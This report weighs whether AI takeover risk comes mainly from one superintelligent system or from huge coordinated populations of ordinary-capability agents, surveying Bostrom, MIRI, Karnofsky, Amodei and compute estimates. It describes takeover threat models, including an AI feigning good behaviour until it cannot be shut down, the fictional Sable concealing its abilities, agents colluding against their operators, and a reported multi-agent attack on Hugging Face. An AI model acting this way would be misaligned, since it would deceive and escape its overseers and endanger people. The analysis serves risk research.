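# Does AI Risk Come Mainly from General Intelligence or from Coordination?

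## What the question means

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous disagree about what would make it so. The older view is that the danger comes from intelligence. A system that can solve problems no human can could also outplan anyone who tried to stop it, and on this view one such system would be enough. Others worry more about many AI systems of ordinary professional ability working together fast and without stopping. A third group focuses on the markets, institutions and networks that people connect AI systems to.

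The question is whether one AI system far more intelligent than any person is more dangerous than a hundred thousand systems working together, each about as capable as a good engineer. It became urgent in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, by Greenblatt's (2026) count, joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. People who fear the single system will want to limit how capable models become, while people who fear the large group will care more about how many systems run at once and what they communicate to each other. Some of the disagreement arises because most of the words in the question are used in more than one way.

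### Intelligence, coordination, speed and persistence

General intelligence, or raw capability, is how hard a problem one AI system can solve by itself, across many kinds of task. A chess program that beats every human player has almost no general intelligence, because it can do only one kind of task. If a system needs the help of fifty others to get an answer, the answer is evidence of the group's capability rather than the system's own.

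Coordination means that several agents fit their actions together, by dividing work, sharing findings or following common rules. It comes in degrees, and among AIs it is superhuman when it is larger in scale, faster or more reliable than in any human organisation. This definition does not require each AI to have any particular level of ability.

Speed is how much thinking and acting an agent does per hour of human time. Persistence is continuing to pursue an aim past obstacles and over long periods. It is the easiest of the four terms to misread, because it sounds like stubbornness or a will to live. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace persistence to ordinary design choices such as memory, scheduled runs and workflows with many steps. It doesn't require any single program to keep running, just as a tax office can go on pursuing a claim after the clerk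 who opened the file has retired. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating duration as a measure of danger, since a process that runs for months may be tightly constrained and one brief action may have lasting effects.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The contrast between a clever system and a well-organised crowd goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field, and he distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of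 many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts.

The present dispute is roughly between quality and collective superintelligence, two of the three forms Bostrom distinguishes, with both sides also claiming the third, speed. Bostrom says the forms differ in their direct reach, meaning what they can do straight away, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time produce the others. A large enough group of engineer-level AIs could design a cleverer one, and a clever one could make copies of itself. If that's right, the remaining dispute is about which form arrives first and whether people could still intervene when it did.

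The reading-group guide goes further and questions whether the collective form is a separate kind at all, since it looks like a way of being faster or doing better work. It is also an inefficient way, because the group has to divide the task and communicate, and it can't match the pace of one fast mind. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. This is a decent argument for preferring a fast system to a comparable crowd, but it is much less relevant to comparing a crowd with a single slow genius, which is closer to this report's question.

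More recent usage blurs the distinction again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans, which already compares a single system with a group. The report also lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up present methods, new paradigms and AI that improves AI, and says that several routes may run in parallel. Someone who says that superintelligence is the danger may therefore not be choosing between general intelligence and coordination as the main source of risk.

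### Agents, instances and swarms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (Newport, 2026) explains that an agent is run by an ordinary computer program in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of the task and what has happened so far, carries out the next action the model returns, and repeats the process with the result added.

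A model is in effect a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Developers pay for the training once, and then whoever holds the file can load it on more hardware and run it again. Each running process is an instance, or copy. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. Two deployments of the same weights are still the same model, even when they behave differently. People can't be copied this way, so a second good engineer takes another twenty-odd years of upbringing and schooling.

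A hundred thousand is therefore not an unrealistic number. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that held for a decade, developers could run about ten billion times as many instances as they can today. Even with no growth in spending, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over the decade. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues note that each instance of a better model may need much more compute. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the number of copies is a poor measure of what a group can do, because instances need memory, energy, local information and permissions, and may all share the same weakness.

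It isn't obvious how to count AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that launches seventeen instances of itself for one job, which could count as one agent or seventeen. Counting is hard partly because "copying" an agent can mean copying the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Two instances that share only their weights may be working on opposite sides of a lawsuit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a finer scheme from the philosopher David Chalmers, who wants to identify the individual we talk to. He distinguishes the model, the hardware that runs it for a time, the model as it runs on one conversation, and the "thread", a series of such runs in which each takes over the context of the last. The thread is also useful for thinking about risk, because it shows how an aim can outlast every process that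 serves it. The safest convention is to count running processes and not to assume without evidence that they share an aim.

A swarm is a large group of agents that exchange messages and work in parallel, with or without a leader. Newport notes that everyday coding tools use swarms mostly to keep prompts uncluttered. One loop hands a sub-task to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt and reports back.

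### Four things called coordination

In the simplest case of coordination, an operator or a lead agent gives many copies of an AI system parts of the same job. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) cites the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem.

Separately launched agents can also find each other and cooperate without being assigned a common task. For example, an operator starts hundreds of agents side by side, each with its own work, and they make contact and begin to divide labour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were of this kind, as Newport acknowledged in a correction to the original post. Such cooperation is usually called collusion when the people responsible for the agents did not want it.

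Those who call coordination the main danger have one or the other of these in mind. People also use the word for agents that affect each other without intending to. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes 1,000 agents in a virtual room, each choosing between two meaningless options. They drifted into agreement without being rewarded for it or told to. More worrying cases are easy to construct. Systems that share a model or a source of data can make the same mistake at once (a correlated failure), and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that dependencies between institutions can then spread the mistake without any AI directing the process. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, conclude that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety depends on the world the agents share. This is a rival explanation,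 in which the danger comes from neither a brilliant system nor a united group. Counting it as coordination would make the coordination side right by definition.

Finally, people fail to agree on limits to AI. Companies and governments that would each prefer a slower race may keep racing because none trusts the others to slow down. Davenport, who wants large swarms outlawed, writes that calls to pace frontier AI development had become a loud chorus by September 2026. This is also a serious coordination problem, but it concerns why people build dangerous systems, not what makes those systems dangerous. An agreement might be needed whichever side is right about that.

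### A reading aid

A rough expression helps to keep the factors apart. It is a reading aid and not a law:

useful work ≈ N × s × t × k

Here N is the number of instances, s is the speed of each compared with a person, t is the time they run, and k is the share of their effort not lost to coordination (waiting, duplicating work, reading messages and clearing up misunderstandings). The work counts only on steps that at least one instance can do.

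Suppose, using made-up figures, that each of the hundred thousand engineer-level systems works at twice an engineer's speed for all 168 hours of the week, and that the group wastes 70% of its effort, so k is 0.3. That gives 100,000 × 2 × 168 × 0.3, or about ten million engineer-hours a week, the output of some 250,000 engineers on forty-hour weeks. The far cleverer system, running alone at the same speed, wastes nothing on coordination and does 336 engineer-hours a week. Suppose both are given a project with a million hours of ordinary engineering, which divides easily, and one step that no good engineer could take. The group finishes the ordinary part in about 17 hours but cannot take the hard step, even with another hundred thousand instances. The cleverer system can take the hard step but needs about 57 years for the ordinary part.

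Those who stress intelligence focus on the proviso. They expect any serious attempt to seize control to include hard steps, and they would add that a cleverer system could look for a different plan. If it found one that took a thousand hours of work, it would finish in three weeks. Those who stress coordination focus on N, s, t and k. They question whether the hard step exists, since a great deal of power in the world comes from ordinary competent work in enormous quantities. The third group considers the expression irrelevant because it leaves out permissions, resources and authority, and because in a fragile enough network one consequential action could start a cascade with hardly any useful work behind it.

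The example also separates things that would probably arrive together. Whoever trained the cleverer system could run many copies of it too, if they could afford to, and would then have high N without the obstacle.

The multiplication is also unreliable. It treats speed and numbers as interchangeable, but the case of the ten people searching the internet shows that they are not. It also treats k as fixed, when k surely depends on N and on how the group is organised. In the worst case, k can be close to zero. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents did no better as a society than individual frontier models on complex reasoning and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts received no reply. Nobody had organised those agents for a common job, so the result does not limit what an organised group could do, but it does show that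 numbers alone add very little. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, emphasises the proviso, arguing that more agents add speed but much less ability on harder problems.

### What "main driver" could mean

Someone who says that intelligence, or coordination, is the main driver of AI risk might mean that it is necessary, so that there would be no catastrophe without it. They might instead mean that it is sufficient, so that catastrophe would follow whatever else were true, or that changing it would reduce the risk more than changing anything else.

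Each side's case is weakest if it claims that its factor is sufficient for AI risk. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger, because its effects depend on what the system can reach, what people allow it to do and whether safeguards hold. The same reasoning applies to coordination, since a hundred thousand perfectly coordinated agents threaten nobody if they have a harmless aim or no access to anything.

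Whether general intelligence is necessary is more contested. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that a system can be highly consequential without being superior in every domain, since specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can create serious risks. That seems right, but it shows only that *superhuman* general intelligence is unnecessary. Some level of ability is still necessary, or the hundred thousand could not do an engineer's work. The disagreement is about how high that level is and whether good coordination lowers it.

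The last reading matters most for policy, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two. Oxygen is necessary for every house fire, but fire brigades don't try to remove it from houses. What is worth changing depends on what people can change, how difficult that would be, and whether the danger would arise in another way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that changes to deployment, such as limits on access and execution, can improve safety without changing the model. Someone could therefore believe that very high intelligence is necessary for a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, and still think that the easiest protection is to restrict how many agents run together and what they may communicate to each other.

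## The case that individual intelligence is the main driver

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would wipe them out, whoever built it. Bostrom supplies much of the reasoning about why quality of thought matters so much. Holden Karnofsky prefers a different argument, but in his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* he calls the argument from superintelligence the "standard" one.

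### The argument

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their reasoning as a proof, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than any human.
2. Some plans and inventions are out of reach for any number of weaker minds.
3. A large enough gap in ability decides who wins a conflict.
4. Good coordination is itself something that intelligence produces, so a much more intelligent AI would also organise its copies and allies better than people organise themselves.
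5. With anything like present methods, developers cannot reliably give such an AI the goals they intend, and an AI with other goals will treat people as obstacles or rivals.
6. Therefore, if anyone builds an AI far more intelligent than people with anything like present methods, it will very probably take control, and people will not be able to stop it by outnumbering or out-organising it.

The claim about goals applies equally to a large group, so it supports neither side of the dispute. The rest of the argument supports the view that individual intelligence is the main driver of AI risk.

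Bostrom sees room for intelligence above the human level. He writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first. MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the institute's position, adds that the growth of our brains was held back because the human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking. Giving an AI ten times the computing power, by contrast, is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

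The claim that more minds can't replace smarter ones rests on a comparison with animals. Adding chimpanzees to a troop doesn't bring it any closer to designing a radio, because none of them can take even the first step. If some inventions are as far beyond us as the radio is beyond chimpanzees, a hundred thousand good engineers won't invent them either.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. People with enough paper and time could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including a superintelligent one, so in principle a large enough crowd can work out anything a machine can. But someone would first have to write the program, and the crowd would then need far more time than anyone has. Bostrom's version is about what people can do in practice, which is enough for the argument.

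Human history offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one participant remarks that there may now be a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, and better trained ones, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. The same participant estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries and that nobody can invent general relativity twice, which would explain the decline without a shortage of genius.

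The participant blames poor organisation, arguing that scientists cannot read, or even notice, most of what their colleagues produce, and that fixing this would have effects comparable to a sudden leap in machine intelligence. If so, the missing Mozarts and Newtons are evidence of how much is lost to poor coordination.

MIRI expects the more intelligent side to win a conflict because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century. It pictures a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. Their research would speed up less than their thinking, because they would have to wait for experiments. MIRI replies that they would need few real tests because they would plan carefully and run simulations,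 as designers of space probes do.

Bostrom's short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, attributes coordination to intelligence: "It is our brains that are responsible for the complex social organization" behind modern civilisation. If so, coordination is an effect of intelligence rather than a rival to it. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AIs. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he expects highly capable AIs with different goals to strike bargains that leave each at least as well off as fighting would. Ideally they would read each other's code and adopt a single utility function, a common ranking of outcomes that reflects the bargain. Several equally powerful AIs would then behave like one, and people could not rely on them to keep each other in check.

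Bayesian Investor doubts that AIs would merge so neatly, because an AI's values may not reduce to an explicit function and one AI may not know whether another is being honest about its code. These are good reasons to doubt a perfect merger but weaker reasons to doubt an alliance, since people form alliances without fully knowing each other's values or being certain that their allies are honest.

### Which abilities matter

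"Far more intelligent than people" covers a great many abilities, and most of them are irrelevant to taking control. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* therefore proposes a narrower threshold, the "strategically superhuman" agent, which is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among people, world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have the relevant skills. The essay lists three kinds:

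- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, and above all predicting individuals and groups of people;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- robust planning and the acquisition of resources over years, with the ability to adjust plans as situations change.

An AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube may still be strategically superhuman, because it can pay or persuade someone else to solve one. An AI could also be superb at research and not be strategically superhuman. The essay allows that this might happen to an AI that improves itself very quickly but has to learn about people without dealing with them in real time, though its author finds this implausible.

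This definition improves on "general intelligence" because it specifies which abilities would let an AI win. It also includes coordination twice, by listing delegation and coalition building among those abilities and by using the best human *groups* as the standard of comparison. The agent needn't be a single brilliant mind, so a well-run organisation of engineer-level copies would qualify if it outperformed every human organisation and we were willing to call it one agent.

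Strategic ability in this sense also depends on circumstances. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with no money would not doom anyone, the author agreed, because an agent without the resources to act is not strategically superhuman. Another commenter pointed out that people will have AI tools of their own, so an AI would need to be more capable to count as strategically superhuman. The author accepted that the threshold could rise but put little hope in it, since AIs could copy most of the methods that make people more effective. That reply seems right about methods but less convincing about resources, because people start out with the factories, armies and legal authority, and an AI can't get those by copying a technique.

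### The threat model

In this threat model, the danger comes from one AI system, or from a group of copies so unified that it behaves like one. Developers scale up their models, or let AIs take over AI research, until a system becomes capable enough to defeat human opposition. The system has a goal that nobody intended. It has a reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or switch it off, and it acts once they can't. MIRI writes that such an adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and could prepare many approaches at once, only one of which has to work.

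Yudkowsky expects very little time to pass between an AI gaining its first dangerous ability and using it. In an exchange about economic forecasts, he described a future in which growth stays at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He and the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical, had already debated in a long series of blog posts in 2008 whether an AI would improve itself so quickly.

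The case for expecting sudden change is that gradual causes can have abrupt effects. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of nuclear fission. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one further neutron, but a little more uranium can raise that number above one, and the reaction then runs away. They suspect that AI has similar thresholds and say that nobody knows where they are. Automating AI research might be one, and in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they write that AI could cross it quietly in a laboratory, with no earlier accident to alert anyone.

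The argument does not depend on a short interval, however. Yudkowsky and Soares say on If Anyone Builds It that they need only assume that AIs keep getting better at "predicting and steering the world" until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. How quickly this happens affects how early people have to act.

Bayesian Investor expects more warning, and is about 85% confident that, before any AI can conquer the world, some AI will convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons. The book's fictional AI, Sable, could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but holds back because success would attract attention. If real AIs hid their abilities this way, voters might not be convinced in time. Even voters who knew what AIs could do might get little warning of a particular AI's goals, which is the warning that would matter most.

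### Chimpanzees, brains and culture

This case relies most heavily on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, but the main parts are the same, and Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It stresses that ours contain no special engineering module. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet humans have been to the moon, and chimpanzees depend on us for survival. If a modest difference in brains gave us that much power over chimpanzees, a modest difference between our brains and a machine could give the machine similar power over us.

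The timing of human progress fits this reading poorly. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the great leap in human abilities did not come soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with brains like ours lived as foragers for most of the history of our species, and none of them could have built a rocket, because they lacked the knowledge that later generations accumulated. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, told Harvard Magazine, in *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), that our capacity for culture was a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. If he is right, Bostrom's claim that social organisation comes from brains is true but misleading, because brains might be good at learning from others without being especially good at solving problems alone. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling's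 Secret Weapon*, concludes that we have less to fear from very intelligent machines than many people think.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by human culture, and the animals never learned to hold a conversation. An individual needs a certain kind of brain to benefit from culture. In our ancestors, the ability to reason generally and the ability to build on other people's knowledge seem to have developed together, and we can't determine from a single case how much each contributed.

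Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know either. They write that the decisive change may have been "our ability to communicate", or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the beginning. This helps defend the idea of thresholds but weakens the comparison between chimpanzees facing humans and humans facing AI. Chimpanzees can't use the knowledge humans have accumulated over thousands of years, whereas people and AIs would start from largely the same knowledge.

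*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises a different doubt. If greater intelligence generally decided conflicts, the cleverest animal in each area should control the local ecosystem, and this does not seem to happen. The pattern looks more like a single divide between humans and all other animals. There might be a second divide above us, but according to the essay there is no reason to be 90% confident of it.

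Vinding adds that we understand any possible superior mind far better than chimpanzees understand us, since we can reason about it using game theory and evolutionary theory. MIRI's comparison with chess is a good reply. A strong player who understands the rules perfectly and knows in general terms how the chess program Stockfish wins still loses to it every time. That knowledge helps the player somewhat in deciding whether to play, but not much during the game.

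### How much room is enough?

The Go example shows that human experts can fall far short of the best possible performance. But Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a program can easily practise against itself. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of self-play. An AI in conflict with people would need information it could get only by observing the world, and it could not rehearse the conflict a million times beforehand. It is therefore much less certain how far an AI could surpass the best human strategists than how far it could surpass the best Go players.

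An AI might not need to be much more intelligent than humans to be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes two ways superhuman AI might rapidly destroy humanity. It might become exceptionally intelligent, or highly destructive ideas might be within reach of minds only slightly better than ours. The second possibility makes the danger more plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that quantity cannot replace quality, because a very large and fast group of AIs at the level of the best human scientists would also have a fair chance of finding an idea just beyond those scientists.

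Likewise, MIRI's most vivid illustration of superintelligence, its nation of scientists, is an example of Bostrom's speed and collective forms. Its members are only as intelligent as brilliant humans, and the nation is formidable because it is fast and its members work together. MIRI calls this a minimum and expects real superintelligence to have "qualitatively better thoughts" as well. But if the minimum is enough to win, better thoughts are not necessary.

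### Sable and its 200,000 processors

The book's own scenario relies heavily on parallel work. Its AI, Sable, belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, quotes the passages that describe how Sable thinks. Sable follows a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better the more machines it runs on. It reasons in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers that take the place of words. It runs on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for sixteen hours and produces a hundred vectors a second on each, or over a trillion in total. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to match it. Later in the story, Sable uses separate instances of itself and builds narrower versions for particular fields,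 such as biomedicine.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that Sable is a crowd. Sable, they write, is "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than like 200,000 people talking. In the rough expression for useful work, N is enormous and k is close to one, because hardly any effort goes into messages and misunderstandings. Whether to call Sable one mind or a perfectly coordinated group is partly a matter of words, but it makes some practical difference. A limit on computing power would restrain both Sable and a swarm, while a rule about what agents may say to each other would do nothing about a single mind.

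The video series AI in Context retells the story with many separate copies that reason in ordinary words instead of a single mind, partly to keep it simple and partly to bring it closer to current AIs. The series says that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily require major breakthroughs in design, because more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The plot still works after the change. This is only weak evidence that having a single mind matters little, since writers can make a plot work under most changes, but it does show that the story never depended on one mind having an idea that no group could reach.

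In the scenario, then, scale and parallel running could take an AI a long way before it was superintelligent. This doesn't mean that engineer-level ability would be enough, because Sable can already do mathematics that no one else had been able to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two replies. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they deliberately made events especially slow and comprehensible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that the scenario is one route among many, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize those arguments too, complaining in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

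In one of the alternative routes that Yudkowsky and Soares sketch, there is no breakthrough. AIs spread gradually through the economy, people patch problems as they appear, and on an otherwise ordinary day the world passes the point at which "coordinated AIs would succeed at cutting humanity out of the loop". This is very close to the coordination view. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept it because they conclude that AIs will surpass us, and whether one AI does so or many matters little to their argument.

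Whether individual intelligence is the main driver matters for deciding what to limit. Showing that it is requires identifying a step that a takeover needs and that no large group of engineer-level AIs could take or find a way around. Neither the chimpanzee comparison nor the Sable example includes such a step. Defenders of the view can correctly answer that if no such step exists, the danger arrives sooner. But in that case, a limit on each model's intelligence would come too late.

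## The case that numbers, speed and cooperation are enough

If no step in a takeover requires superhuman intelligence, a large enough number of AIs with ordinary ability might be able to carry one out. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in June 2022, in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He accepts that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but thinks that "merely human-level" AI could also defeat humanity if its population and resources grew to rival ours.

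### From one trained system to 300 million workers

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train an AI that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and not much beyond that.
2. Training this AI takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it.
3. Once training ends, the developers can therefore use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies.
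4. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and some of them find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number grows into the billions.
5. If the copies coordinate against people, they have a population and an economy on the scale of humanity's, and they could win.

Karnofsky assumes the coordination. He asks readers to suppose that people consistently build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and he leaves the reason to later posts. His argument is therefore about what such a population could do if it tried, and doesn't address whether copies would in fact cooperate.

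The third step rests on a short calculation. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second.

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 300 million years

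The computation used to create one AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky says this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The 300 million figure is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted a year, the same hardware could run 300 million copies at once. If it lasted three months, the hardware must have been four times as powerful and could run 1.2 billion.

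This is a 2022 estimate for an AI that arrives around 2036, and both inputs are rough. It assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central figure. Raising that input alone to her figure would leave about 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would make the number higher, because training would take more computation too. Even if the ratio of training to running computation were too high by a factor of a hundred, there would still be three million copies.

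The fourth step is weaker, because the first batch of copies would equal only 5 to 10% of the working-age population, and people would own nearly everything. The copies would have to multiply, which takes chips, factories and power stations. Karnofsky answers that people would do most of this work for them, because running more AIs is profitable.

### How many could run now?

Li and Bye (2026) report in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres.

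Estimates of the resulting workforce have risen quickly. *Counting AGIs* quotes an early estimate that about 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a fuller calculation for a single company, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, and on that basis it is equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million workers, compared with 2.1 million at the world's largest employer, and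 a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Karnofsky's method gives a lower figure for the same hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could use around 10²⁵ operations a day to run models, which is enough for about 1.2 million copies if each needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed. The difference between the two figures gives a fair idea of how uncertain all such counts are.

Li and Bye looked at the whole industry a year later. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make and how many agents each chip could run. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million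 knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, a figure that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats as an upper bound. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also finds that the capacity to run agents is growing faster than the hardware, with a 4.6-fold increase against 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

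So the hardware for a population like Karnofsky's may exist about a decade before 2036, but the population itself may not. Epoch AI counts digital workers only for tasks that AI can already do, whereas Karnofsky's copies could do any remote job. The chips in Li and Bye's estimate belong to many competing companies, which also need them for training and experiments, and slow data centre construction could delay their deployment. None of these figures measures how many agents would share an aim.

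### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, combines numbers and speed with much greater ability in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its developer could run these instances on the hardware used to train the model, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software might slow them down.

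A million such instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when a country of 50 million people suddenly appears. All of them are far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he considers that choice a real risk but not inevitable.

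The example shows that the head of a leading developer expects genius and large numbers to arrive together. Because it combines the two, it can't show which of them makes the inhabitants dangerous. Karnofsky argues, in effect, that the country would still be alarming if its inhabitants were merely good at their jobs.

### What copies have that people lack

A hundred thousand copies of an engineer would differ in several ways from a firm with a hundred thousand engineers. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power, many of which would help a group work together.

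A developer can copy an AI exactly and almost instantly. The copy can include the AI's memory as well as its weights, so after one instance spends a month learning a job, the developer can make a thousand with the same experience. The developer can halt them when demand falls and resume them later without losing anything, whereas a human firm loses much of what its employees know when they leave.

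Copies of an AI agent have identical skills, so if one can do a job, the rest can too, and a planner doesn't have to find out who is good at what. The copies also don't sleep, so even at human speed, one agent covers the hours of about four full-time employees.

Communication may matter most. A manager can follow the work of only a few people, so large organisations need layers of management. If everyone supervises ten others, a hundred thousand people need about five layers, and information can get lost at each. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. If each of a hundred thousand agents sent in a 200-word report every hour, the reports would total 20 million words, or about two hundred books. A person would need around eight months of working days to read one hour's reports, but current models can take in several books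 within seconds. Reading quickly doesn't guarantee that the coordinator could work out what the reports implied and what everyone should do next.

Identical copies might also be able to learn directly from each other's experience by pooling the changes that training would make to each one's weights. This is mostly a prospect for now, because developers freeze the weights of current models after training. Agents instead have to share findings through messages and files, and a record of what one agent did may not be enough to teach another how to make decisions.

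Sameness also has a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues write that collective intelligence in human organisations seems to depend on working in parallel and on the diversity that comes from specialising. Copies can clearly work in parallel, but whether copies with different instructions can provide useful diversity is an open research question.

### What human history suggests

Karnofsky treats a population as powerful because of what its members do together, and human history offers some support for this. Joseph Henrich argues that people prosper because they inherit tools, recipes and customs that no individual could have worked out alone. Capable individuals do badly without this inheritance. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had found a plant that those people ate, but didn't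 know how to prepare it properly.

Numbers matter in this account because a larger and better connected population makes more improvements and forgets fewer of them. Henrich argues that Tasmanians' tools became simpler over thousands of years after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, because each generation had fewer people to learn from. Other anthropologists dispute that explanation.

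*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, applies similar reasoning to AI. It describes each earlier leap in intelligence as the appearance of a new social unit of thought, without any upgrade to individual brains. Language made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", by which knowledge builds up without anyone reconstructing all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who used a grain accounting system did not understand its role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe. Large language models already benefit from all this, because developers train them on its written record.

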